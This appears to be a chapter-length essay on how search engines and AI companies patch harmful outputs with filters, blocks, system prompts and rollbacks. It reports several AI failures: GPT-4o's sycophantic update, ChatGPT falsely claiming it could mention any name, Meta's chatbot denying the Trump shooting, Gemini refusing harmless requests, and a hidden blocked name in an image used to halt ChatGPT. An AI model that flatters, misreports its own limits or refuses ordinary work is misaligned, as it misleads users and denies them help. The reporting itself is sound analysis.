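Filters also remove harmless suggestions by mistake. Hazen and colleagues give three examples that look like insults: "stupid girl jennifer nettles", "judd apatow sick in the head" and "prince william trash". "Stupid Girl" is a song by Jennifer Nettles, and *Sick in the Head* is a book by Judd Apatow. The last query is probably about rubbish collection in Prince William County, Virginia.

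More examples of insults wouldn't teach a filter to recognise these, because someone could type the same words, such as "prince william trash", as an insult. Working out what most people mean by that query requires knowing that the county exists or looking at the pages the search returns. Hazen and colleagues recommend checking queries against a database of creative works and businesses. This would fix the queries for the song and the book, though presumably not a query for a new song that nobody had added yet.

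Whether to suppress a search suggestion sometimes depends on whether the person it names is alive. The researchers think a search engine may not need to suppress "was woodrow wilson a racist", since people asking about a long-dead president are probably interested in history. The same question about a serving politician could be an attempt to spread an accusation.

### How many harmless suggestions a good filter removes

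Even a very accurate filter can remove more harmless suggestions than bad ones. Suppose autocomplete has 10 million suggestions and 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000, are bad. A filter that catches 99 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would remove 9,900 bad suggestions and 99,900 harmless ones, so about ten out of every eleven removals would be mistakes.

A classifier usually gives each suggestion a score, and the system removes everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad suggestions but also flags more good ones. The rates in this table are invented to show how the balance might shift:

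| Threshold | Bad ones caught | Good ones flagged | Bad removed | Good removed | Bad left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 70% | 0.01% | 7,000 | 999 | 3,000 |
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 99% | 1% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 100 |
| Low | 99.9% | 5% | 9,990 | 499,500 | 10 |

Stopping the last few bad suggestions loses by far the most good ones per bad one stopped. Going from the high threshold to the medium one stops another 900 bad suggestions and loses another 89,910 good ones, or about 100 good ones for each bad one. Going from medium to low loses about 4,400 good suggestions for each bad one. A company therefore has to decide how many harmless suggestions it would give up to stop one more bad one. The number could reasonably be high in autocomplete, where losing a suggestion means a few more seconds of typing, and higher still if the bad suggestion falsely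 accuses a private person of murder.

The balance also depends on how common bad suggestions are. If half of the 1,000 completions of some opening are bad, the medium threshold removes 495 bad ones and only 5 good ones. The same classifier therefore works very well after "jews are" but removes too many good suggestions for each bad one across autocomplete as a whole, which is a good reason to apply the strictest rules only where bad suggestions are common.

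### Google Photos and gorillas

Google Photos recognises what is in people's pictures so that they can search them. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

More than two years later, WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) described a test with 40,000 images, many showing animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four terms. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked, and the app found capuchin monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey".

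The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) suggests that the block had since grown. In a test with 44 images, searches for baboons and orangutans now failed too, and lemurs were the only primates the app could find. Apple's photo app had much the same gap, and Apple wouldn't explain it.

Blocking a label removes every correct use of it along with the mistakes. Google's spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, agreed with removing the gorilla label, "at least for a while". Their argument is strong, since few people need to find a gorilla among their pictures and the mistake repeats an old racist insult.

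Deciding when to end the block is harder. Two former employees blamed training data with too few photos of Black people, and Google said it had since diversified its data. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, suspected that the app could now tell people from apes but that Google feared another mistake. Testing might not show whether the label is safe to restore. If Google tried it on three million photos of people without a single error, it could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below one in a million. But Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018. If each had 100 photos of people, an error rate of one in a million would mean 50,000 mistakes.

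As long as the block stays in place, users can't find gorillas or tell whether the repair worked. The block also doesn't protect other products. Years after the incident, a Google home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a former employee, and engineers rushed to fix it before release.

Google Photos still has overly broad blocks. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported in August that the app was blocking searches for "weed", "cannabis" and "joints", even where cannabis is legal. Users are searching their own pictures, so it's hard to see whom the block protects. It presumably also stops gardeners from finding their photos of weeds.

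### The attempted assassination of Donald Trump

A gunman shot at Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024. Two weeks later, people noticed that Google wasn't suggesting searches about it. Screenshots showed that typing "attempted assassination of tr" produced a suggestion about Harry Truman but none about Trump. Trump and members of Congress spread the claim that Google was interfering in the election, and the posts got more than a million likes and shares, according to AP's *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024).

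In a letter to Senator Roger Marshall, Google's head of government affairs for the United States and Canada blamed an old safety rule (Isakowitz, 2024). The rule keeps autocomplete from making predictions about hypothetical violence against current political figures, but exempts historical figures such as Truman. It applied to whole categories of search rather than particular events, so searches about an attempt on Trump's life still counted as hypothetical after one had happened.

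Some outside evidence supports this explanation. VERIFY, a fact-checking service, tried "Biden assassination attempt" and "Harris assassination attempt" and found that Google wouldn't suggest those either. Full searches about the shooting also worked normally each time AP checked. Another complaint, that "president donald" led to "president donald duck", involved a separate bug. Cercone and Swann (2024), who investigated the claims for the fact-checker PolitiFact, report that Google said "President Ba" had similarly produced "President Barbie" instead of Barack Obama.

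The shooting on 13 July made a sensible safety rule wrong. A moderator could have allowed a few phrases about it that evening, but Google began rolling out improvements on 29 July, 16 days later. Isakowitz stressed that these were "systematic improvements – not manual fixes". They were also inconsistent at first. On 30 July, AP found that typing "attempted assassination of" brought up Trump's name, but adding "tr" made it disappear.

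Google may have wanted to avoid editing anything about a candidate by hand before an election. But its automatic rule led to the same accusation of bias that a manual edit might have caused. In 2020, Hazen and colleagues had proposed a possible remedy: allowing a normally unacceptable suggestion while its subject is in the news.

Meta had similar trouble that month. Its chatbot was at risk of repeating early rumours about the shooting, so the company programmed it not to answer questions on the subject. Kaplan (2024), in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, admitted that Meta should have updated the replies sooner. The ban blocked good answers too, and in a few cases the chatbot answered anyway and denied that the shooting had happened.

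Meta also put a fact-check label on a doctored photo in which the Secret Service agents around Trump seemed to be smiling. Its software automatically adds such labels to near-identical copies, so it labelled the real photo too. This is useful because people often crop or recompress false pictures, but here the small difference between the two photos was what made one of them false.

### Gemini's historical pictures

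Both rules about the shooting removed things that people wanted. A broad fix can also create falsehoods. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Vikings and Second World War German soldiers, and of female popes. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", and Google paused the feature within weeks of launching it (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

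Image generators tend to draw doctors as men and nurses as women, and Google wanted someone who asked for football players to see a range of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice-president at Google, explained that the company's "tuning" for this purpose hadn't allowed for requests that clearly shouldn't show a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning involved training the model or adding an instruction to people's requests.

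In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Wan, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured how such an instruction affects other image generators. They collected 756 examples of groups who took part in historical events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States, and asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and an older model, Stable Diffusion, to draw them with and without a phrase like "from diverse racial groups". They then used software to classify the faces and compared the results with facts from Wikipedia. The instructions reduced factual accuracy by 11 percent on average.

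One of their measures was the share of seven racial groups that a picture correctly included or left out. DALL-E 3 scored about 65 percent without any diversity instruction, and one such instruction lowered this to about 57 percent. The researchers then kept that instruction but had a language model look up who had really been involved and add those facts to the request. The score rose to about 69 percent, higher than with no instruction.

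Google's fix for Gemini applied the same preference to a picture of a Viking as to one of a person walking a dog. Wan and colleagues' results suggest that checking the facts first can avoid much of the damage, so Gemini's pictures don't show that Google should have left the original bias alone. The check adds a step for every picture and depends on the language model finding the right facts.

Too little diversity was still the more common fault a year later. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested nine image generators on 60 descriptions of people. Twenty of the descriptions, such as "farmer", left both race and gender open. The researchers measured how many of the groups that fit a description appeared in the images, and how often the images showed groups that didn't fit. Most generators, including Google's Imagen 3, rarely showed people who didn't fit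 the description, but their range of people was too narrow. Adobe's Firefly showed the widest range but made more mistakes of the kind that had embarrassed Google.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried several corrections on a newer version of Stable Diffusion. Adding race and gender at random made the images more diverse but led to errors. The best method had a language model decide which attributes a request left open and rewrite it accordingly, and it beat Firefly and the uncorrected model on both measures. The test was small and used another AI model to classify the people in the pictures, but its result matches Wan and colleagues' finding that a broad fix works better when it accounts for what the person asked for.

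### Withdrawing the feature

A company can also switch the whole feature off, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people. This stops the good outputs along with the bad ones. It also prevents outsiders from testing the feature. Wan and colleagues couldn't include Gemini in their experiments for this reason.

Google withdrew another feature on 31 July 2026, a day after launching it. The feature let people add AI-generated scenes to satellite images in Google Earth. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that Henk van Ess, who investigates events using public sources, asked for scenes including a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and that "Nothing was refused". Google said professionals had been using the tool for useful purposes, but that other people were sharing images that seemed to break its rules.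 A week later, Google hadn't told Hong whether the tool would return (*Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, 2026).

Switching the feature off so soon did little harm, because hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. It also did less to prevent fakes than it might seem, because people could already make them with a little more work. Earlier that year, Iranian media had carried a fake picture of damage to an American base that appeared to combine Google Earth images with Google's AI.

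Google's withdrawal of generated pictures from its search results was more limited. In July 2026 Google announced that AI Overviews would generate pictures on request. In mid-August the recipe website Inspired Taste found an overview with cartoons of the steps for cooking spaghetti squash. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026) quotes the website's complaint that the cartoons were "extremely oversimplified". Inspired Taste pointed out that cutting the squash can be dangerous and that its own recipe shows how to do it safely.

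Google stopped the recipe pictures by the following Monday. Robby Stein, who works on Google's search products, called them a small experiment and said they were separate from the feature announced in July, which generates a picture only when someone asks for one. Barry Schwartz reported this in *Google Search pauses AI-generated images within AI Overviews*.

Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews AI-Generated Images Coming Back* that generated pictures were back for some people by 13 November. He saw them in some of his browsers, but in others the overview displayed a message that it couldn't generate images. His examples were pictures that people had requested, so the unrequested recipe cartoons may not have returned. If they didn't, Google ended up with a sensible compromise, since someone who asks for a drawing is much less likely to mistake it for a cook's own photograph.

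### When a narrow patch does less damage

A narrow patch is likely to do less damage than a broad rule when harmless uses of the same words greatly outnumber harmful ones. A search engine that blocks one reported insult about one politician hides almost nothing useful. If it blocked every name followed by "trash", it would also hide a refuse service, and probably others that nobody at the company has heard of. A broad rule makes more sense when most of what it removes is bad, or when trolls can invent new wordings faster than moderators can list them.

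Narrow patches also suit subjects where the facts change quickly or vary from case to case. The rule on political violence worked only if nobody had recently tried to kill a candidate, and Gemini's tuning worked only if a range of people suited the picture. Both conditions usually held, so the exceptions were easy to miss until they became embarrassing. A patch for one query depends on fewer such conditions, but blocking even one word can remove a lot if the word has mostly innocent uses, as the gorilla block shows.

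A search company can also use a broad filter to find bad suggestions and let people decide which ones to remove. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 109,800 suggestions. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, checking them all would take 305 hours, or about eight working weeks for one person. That would save most of the 99,900 good suggestions, but new queries arrive every day, so the work would never end. This kind of review wouldn't work for Gemini, because its pictures don't exist until somebody asks for them.

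## Which failures get fixed?

Somebody has to notice a failure before a company can choose between a narrow patch and a broad rule. In many of the cases so far, journalists or academics who weren't paid by Google noticed its failures. Critics conclude that companies fix the failures that get publicity. If the critics are right, results will stay worse for groups that reporters seldom write about and for people who use languages reporters seldom read.

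The famous cases can't test this claim, because they were all publicized. A fair test has to include many queries, some of them obscure, and check which ones still bring up something offensive. Several teams have tried this with autocomplete.

### Re-running the exposed queries

In *Algorithmic probing*, Richard Rogers (2023), who studies digital media at the University of Amsterdam, reran Google queries that journalists and researchers had already shown to produce offensive or otherwise troubling results. He checked whether the results had changed, mainly in autocomplete but also in web and image search. He wanted to find Google's "hierarchy of concerns", meaning the subjects it moderates most and those it mostly leaves alone.

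Google moderated religion, ethnicity and sexuality most heavily, though with gaps. It did not moderate stereotypes about old people or about which jobs men and women do. It also moderated more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages.

Somebody had exposed every one of these queries, but the amount of exposure might explain why Google dealt with some and not others. Cadwalladr's article about "are jews evil" ran in a national newspaper. Roy and Ayalon (2020) warned about the stereotypes of old people in *Age and Gender Stereotypes Reflected in Google's Autocomplete Function*, which appeared in The Gerontologist, an academic journal with a much smaller audience. Gendered professions had also received some attention, since Google had changed its image results for "CEO" after researchers criticised them.

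### An audit of three search engines

The queries that journalists exposed are an uneven sample, since each journalist typed whatever seemed worth a story. For their next study, Rogers and his colleague Alina Leidinger asked the same question about a long list of groups and compared the suggestions from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo (Leidinger and Rogers, 2023, *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*).

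They took the groups from two earlier collections used to test language models, removed slang terms, and rearranged the categories to match the traits that Google's policy protects. When they reused the list later that year, it had about 150 groups in eight categories: age, gender, nationality, ethnicity, politics, religion, sexual orientation, and lifestyle (which includes hippies and nerds). The query was "why are [group] so", which prompts the search engine to complete the question with a stereotype.

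Outsiders can't see a removal, so Leidinger and Rogers had to infer it. They saw possible moderation when the search engine gave no suggestions or gave one that didn't fit the query, such as a question about teenagers for "why are schoolgirls so".

By this measure, the search engines moderated sexual orientation, religion, political groups and ethnicity the most, and age and gender the least. The suggestions they showed about age and gender were often derogatory.

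The search engines also moderated their suggestions differently. Leidinger and Rogers (2023) give examples in a November talk, *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?* Google moderated the most, but still completed "why are women so" with "sensitive" and "controlling". DuckDuckGo showed nothing for most sensitive groups, though it offered "shallow" and "self-absorbed" for men. Yahoo let most suggestions through, including "cheap" and "rich" for Jews.

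In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, a later paper that mainly tests language models, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) describe Google as adding positive suggestions for sensitive groups instead of blocking everything. Google may do this deliberately. But Hazen and colleagues showed that a filter that only deletes insults can leave a list full of praise, so Google could have ended up with flattering suggestions without anyone choosing them.

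DuckDuckGo's record is hard to reconcile with the claim that patches follow publicity, because it moderated heavily even though nearly all the well-known scandals were about Google. In 2020 Kayser-Bril thought Google was the only search engine that blocked suggestions for some groups facing discrimination, so DuckDuckGo may have started later, perhaps after seeing what happened to Google. Yahoo, which had already done worst in Kayser-Bril's test, doesn't seem to have learned from Google's scandals.

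### How many stereotypes per group?

The query template came from *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij, 2021), which collected common stereotypes from the same three search engines to compare with what language models had learned. The study used five wordings, including "what makes [group] so" and "why are all [group] so". Google had switched off suggestions for groups such as Black people and Jewish people, so the researchers added the other two search engines. Most of the offensive suggestions came from Yahoo.

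They weren't auditing moderation, but their counts can serve as a rough check on the 2023 results. Dividing the number of stereotypes by the number of groups in each category gives this:

| Category | Groups searched | Stereotypes found | Per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 11 | 171 | 15.5 |
| Gender | 26 | 198 | 7.6 |
| Lifestyle | 19 | 123 | 6.5 |
| Profession | 115 | 713 | 6.2 |
| Politics | 9 | 50 | 5.6 |
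| Country | 73 | 396 | 5.4 |
| Race | 99 | 412 | 4.2 |
| Religion | 10 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Sexuality | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Age and gender again rank highest for stereotypes, and religion and sexuality lowest. The figures combine three search engines and include compliments (comedians are "funny"), so they don't measure harm. They also depend on how often people ask about each group. Even Yahoo, which let many other stereotypes through, offered none about gay, lesbian or transgender people.

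### Gender and the UN Women campaign

Light moderation is hardest to explain by a lack of publicity in the case of gender. In 2013 UN Women, the United Nations agency for women's rights, ran advertisements that placed real Google suggestions, such as "women need to be disciplined", over women's mouths. Probably few complaints about autocomplete have reached more people, and Leidinger and Rogers find it surprising that search engines still moderated gender so lightly ten years later.

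Publicity did help in other cases, sometimes even for groups it wasn't about. In 2016, Google removed the suggestion "are jews evil" but kept "are muslims bad". By 2020, it suggested nothing after "muslims are". Leidinger and Rogers describe this as a common sequence, in which a search company patches one shocking suggestion after bad press and then suppresses suggestions about related groups. Bad press about suggestions for one religion may therefore have led Google to suppress them for others, but the UN Women campaign apparently did much less for women.

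### Baidu and Google

Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, is a useful comparison for Google because it is accountable to a different public. In November 2023, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues put the same question about 146 groups to Google in English and to Baidu in Chinese (*A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, 2024).

Google gave no suggestions for the seven groups defined by sexual orientation. It gave suggestions for only 9 of 30 ethnic groups and 24 of 47 nationalities. Baidu gave suggestions for every nationality, nearly every ethnic group, and five of the seven sexual orientations.

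None of Baidu's suggestions about sexual orientation answered the question the researchers had typed. For example, "Why are bisexual people so" led to "why can't we talk about bisexuality?" Counting only blanks, which makes Baidu look almost unmoderated, could therefore miss some moderation. Baidu may have been steering people away from the subject, or its users may simply ask about it in other ways. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell which, and Baidu doesn't publish a policy on its suggestions. Some of Baidu's blanks, such as those for boomers and hipsters, are probably there because Chinese users don't search for those groups much.

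Liu and colleagues then took the suggestions that did fit the query and had a language model label each one positive, neutral or negative. In almost every category, more than half of these suggestions were negative on both search engines, and the shares were highest for age and gender. Baidu's suggestions were more negative than Google's in most categories, particularly religion, politics, nationality and lifestyle.

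British newspapers and a Western advertising campaign are unlikely to have shaped what Baidu removes. If age and gender attract the most negative suggestions on Baidu too, part of the pattern probably comes from what people type rather than from publicity. In that case, Google may have reduced the negative suggestions about religion and nationality while doing little about age and gender. The labels are crude, though. "Why are poor people so tired" counts as negative, but it could be a sympathetic question.

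The study also shows how much an audit's results depend on wording. Liu and colleagues asked Baidu each question in a formal and a conversational form. Each form produced nearly 1,200 suggestions, but only 579 appeared in both lists. An auditor using a single template could easily conclude that suggestions about a group were moderated when the wording was just unpopular.

### YouTube's suggestions about race

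Google's YouTube has its own autocomplete, which researchers have mostly ignored. Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024), in *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, collected its suggestions in July and August 2023. They wrote 84 queries, such as "can a white person" and "should Asian men", for each of four racial groups. To limit the effect of personal history and location, a program entered each query in a fresh browser window, from five American states and on three occasions.

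Many queries produced nothing relevant to the group:

| Group | Queries without a relevant suggestion, out of 84 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | 57% |
| Black | 49 | 58% |
| Asian | 67 | 80% |
| Hispanic | 77 | 92% |

Ha and colleagues interpret these blanks as a sign that YouTube under-represents Hispanic and Asian people. They also point out that people may search for "Latino" or "Mexican" more than "Hispanic", which would produce blanks without any decision by YouTube. If the blanks came from moderation instead, YouTube would have protected Hispanic people most carefully and Black people hardly more than white people.

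The suggestions are better evidence than the blanks. They included "run like a black man is chasing you" and "black people can't hear smoke detectors", and the second led to videos mocking Black people as lazy. YouTube also suggested searches containing "white lives matter" but none about Black Lives Matter. Other suggestions were useful, such as whether Black people need sunscreen, and some that looked offensive led to videos that attacked the stereotype.

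Google's main search engine showed far fewer suggestions about Black people in the other audits. The contrast with YouTube supports the publicity claim, because the same company was less strict where fewer people had looked. But it doesn't prove the claim, since YouTube's suggestions also depend on its video titles and the researchers used different queries.

### What a missing suggestion can mean

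Google, as quoted by 9to5Google, gives three reasons why an expected suggestion may not appear. Its systems may have detected a possible policy violation, Google may have removed the suggestion after someone reported it, or the search may not be popular enough. The Oxford Internet Institute adds that the search may have become popular too recently. Only the first two reasons involve moderation, and of these only removal after a report is likely to be a patch.

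Popularity doesn't fully explain it either. Graham (2023), in *The ethical dimensions of Google Autocomplete*, quotes Google as saying that the feature "doesn't simply display the most common queries". Autocomplete also predicts words from patterns found across the web, so a common search can be missing from the suggestions, or a rare one can appear, without anyone having intervened.

In the comparison with Baidu, Google was blank for all seven sexual orientations and for 23 of 47 nationalities (49 percent). If low popularity caused every blank among the nationalities, and sexual orientations were just as likely to be unpopular, the chance of all seven being blank would be 0.49 to the seventh power, or about 0.7 percent. Low popularity is therefore a poor explanation for the blanks on sexual orientation, unless people search for gay people and lesbians much less than for the average nationality.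 The evidence is weaker for ethnic groups, where 21 of 30 (70 percent) were blank, because obscure groups on the list might account for the higher rate.

Rogers's re-run deals with this problem better than the larger audits do. Each autocomplete suggestion he looked for had appeared before, so either enough people were searching for it or something else led Google's system to predict it. If the suggestion has since disappeared, either Google removed it or people lost interest. An auditor could check whether people lost interest by looking for the same suggestion on a permissive search engine such as Yahoo. If it still appears there, people are probably still searching for it.

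Low popularity can explain why a suggestion is missing but not why an insulting one still appears. The strongest evidence against Google is therefore that its system kept suggesting stereotypes about women and old people.

### Policy, law and the size of the harm

Google's written rules don't explain those either. Its policy on hateful content names age and gender alongside race, religion and sexual orientation. Both were on the list for autocomplete before Google extended its rules in 2018, according to Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete*. Political groups were not on the list, although the extension covered hateful suggestions about any group. Yet Google moderated suggestions about political groups heavily and those about age and gender lightly.

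The rules leave room for judgement. A reviewer might decide that "why are women so controlling" is rude but not hateful, and that "why are Jews so cheap" is an old slander. Ha and colleagues describe a 2013 study which found that Google's suggestions were more often negative for Muslim, Jewish, gay and Black people than for others. Google now moderates suggestions about roughly the same groups most heavily. Reporters and Google's staff may both have paid attention to these groups because the suggestions about them were worse. Press coverage and removals would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

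Blocking every suggestion about women, men or old people may also remove much more that people want than blocking every suggestion about Mormons, because people ask an enormous number of ordinary questions about these larger groups, many of them about health. That would be a sensible reason for lighter moderation, though Google could still block particular insults.

Legal pressure also affects which failures get fixed. People who sued over autocomplete mostly complained about their own names, and in 2016 Google Poland agreed to remove slanderous suggestions about one person just before the case reached court, according to Kayser-Bril. A stereotype about women gives no individual such an easy claim. But complaints about names did lead to a broad rule that also covers people who never complained or hired a lawyer. Google (2016) explained that it had designed autocomplete not to complete anyone's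 name with something offensive or disparaging, after feedback that this happened too often.

### Languages that fewer people check

Rogers's comparison of languages is perhaps the best evidence that attention matters. A smaller language has fewer searches, but that should reduce suggestions of every kind rather than let more offensive ones survive. The policy against hateful suggestions is also no weaker in Greek or Serbian.

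Spending matters as well as publicity. A classifier needs labelled examples, and a grammar of insults needs someone who knows the insults, so a company that spends less on a language will catch less in it, regardless of press coverage. Southern Europe has plenty of newspapers, so if publicity explains the gap, it may have to be publicity that Google's staff in California can read.

Autocomplete has hardly been studied in many languages. *Algorithmic power and African indigenous languages*, a study of autocomplete, starts from the lack of research on how such technology works with African languages. Zona-M's blog post *The globalization of evil autocompletion* (2020) expresses doubt that any software could handle stereotypes equally well for thousands of different cultures. That's a fair warning against expecting perfect equality, but a company should still hire people who speak the languages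 in which it offers suggestions.

### What Google's records could settle

Google could answer much of this question from its own records. A removal log that gave the rule behind each decision would show whether Google had patched one query or blocked a whole category. If auditors also knew how often people had searched for each missing suggestion, they could tell whether it was missing because of moderation or lack of interest.

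To test the publicity claim, auditors would need more than a list of removals, which would leave out the complaints that Google rejected and the insults that nobody reported. They could compare 100 offensive suggestions that newspapers had printed with 100 equally offensive ones that they hadn't. Reviewers would judge how offensive each suggestion was without knowing whether it had been printed. Publicity would be the likely cause if Google had removed the printed ones much sooner, and mostly in the days after the articles, but not if both sets had disappeared at about the same rate. The same comparison between English and Croatian would show whether Google was slower to act in one language or had received fewer reports in it.

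Existing disclosure falls well short of this. A European Union law, the Digital Services Act, makes large platforms report removals to a public database. But Rogers (2025), in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms*, explains that the entries amount to counts by category and don't refer to the removed posts. The law also gives researchers new rights to data, but the contributors to his book couldn't use them and had to collect what they could from outside the platforms.

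Even complete removal records would leave out how Google chose its rules. The 2018 extension came two months after WIRED's article on offensive suggestions, and only the discussions inside the company would show whether the article prompted it.

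## Patching a language model with filters and system prompts

People usually discover Google's removals by noticing that a suggestion is missing. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users similarly discovered that the chatbot could not write "David Mayer". However they phrased the request, it either refused or showed an error message.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

The model itself could write the name. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also sells other companies access to its models for use in their own software, and the name caused no trouble there. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) therefore attributes the problem to an output filter that ended the conversation whenever the name came up.

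Users soon found five more names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and the dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica suggested that his may have been the first name on the list. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, was also on the list. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist.

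The reasons for blocking the other names are less clear. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls the explanations speculation, including the one in Ars Technica. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data, so the company may have blocked his name because of that. But nobody seemed to know why David Faber, a television news anchor, was on the list, and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor, said he had never asked to be on it. ChatGPT could still write the name of Mark Walters, even though he had sued OpenAI for defamation.

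Blocking a whole name makes some sense as a way to stop a false accusation. A model can phrase the same accusation in countless ways, as the Munich court pointed out about AI Overviews, and a filter would have trouble recognising them all. But almost all of them include the person's name, so a filter on the name would catch them.

A filter on a person's name also blocks everything true about that person, and about anyone else with the same name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Unlike people who lose an autocomplete suggestion, ChatGPT's users had no way round the filter. Turley wrote to The New York Times that he found it chilling for academics to be "falsely named in such accounts and then effectively erased" (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024).

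OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" for privacy protection by mistake. It lifted the block in early December but left the other names on the list blocked. The New York Times also reported on a theatre professor in Manchester called David Mayer, who had trouble travelling and making payments for years before he died in 2023, because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the same name as an alias. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the block was connected to his case.

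The filter also caused a regression by giving strangers a new way to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, who works on prompts at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in barely legible letters in a picture of a maths equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user might not have known why. A website's owner could have put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

ChatGPT couldn't explain the block either. After OpenAI lifted it, a reporter asked the chatbot what had gone wrong. It said it wasn't sure and that it could normally "mention any name", which was false because the filter was still blocking the other five names. The model had no information about the program that checked its text afterwards, so users depended on OpenAI for an explanation. The company said it didn't comment on individual cases.

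### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A filter can easily find a name, but no list of words could describe the fault OpenAI had to correct in April 2025. It had updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the order of events:

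- **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April:** OpenAI released the update to all users.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Staff monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong.
- **Late on Sunday night:** They changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** They began putting back the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

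So the prompt had to work alone for only a day or two. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a partial improvement on Sunday night probably spared many people some bad advice. OpenAI said the change was meant to remove "much of the negative impact", but published no measurements. Supporters of quick removal want companies to use patches this way, as a temporary measure until a better correction is ready.

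The rollback on Monday was closer to a systemic fix than a patch. It corrected every conversation, but it discarded the whole update, including work on memory and more recent information. Nobody had to know the cause to do it.

OpenAI later traced the cause to training. It updates its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Adding a sentence to the system prompt would not have changed any of these signals.

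Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but had no test for it among those it used to decide on a launch. It trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics were good.

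Search companies rely on users to report bad outputs, but users' ratings helped cause the flattery in OpenAI's model. Users may well report an insult in autocomplete, but they are more likely to press thumbs-up than to complain when a model tells them a bad idea is brilliant. Feedback did help OpenAI notice the problem within three days, perhaps because the flattery was so blatant, and a milder version might have lasted much longer.

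### Why Codex must not mention goblins

A year later, OpenAI published the standing instructions for Codex, its coding tool. They prohibited the model GPT-5.5 from talking about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

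OpenAI knew what was causing the goblins, though the patch looks like the work of someone who didn't. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained the cause that same week.

Users had complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to check that word too. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 percent more often than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. Nobody was very alarmed until the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4.

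Staff then found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of replies but 66.7 percent of the mentions, a rate per reply about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

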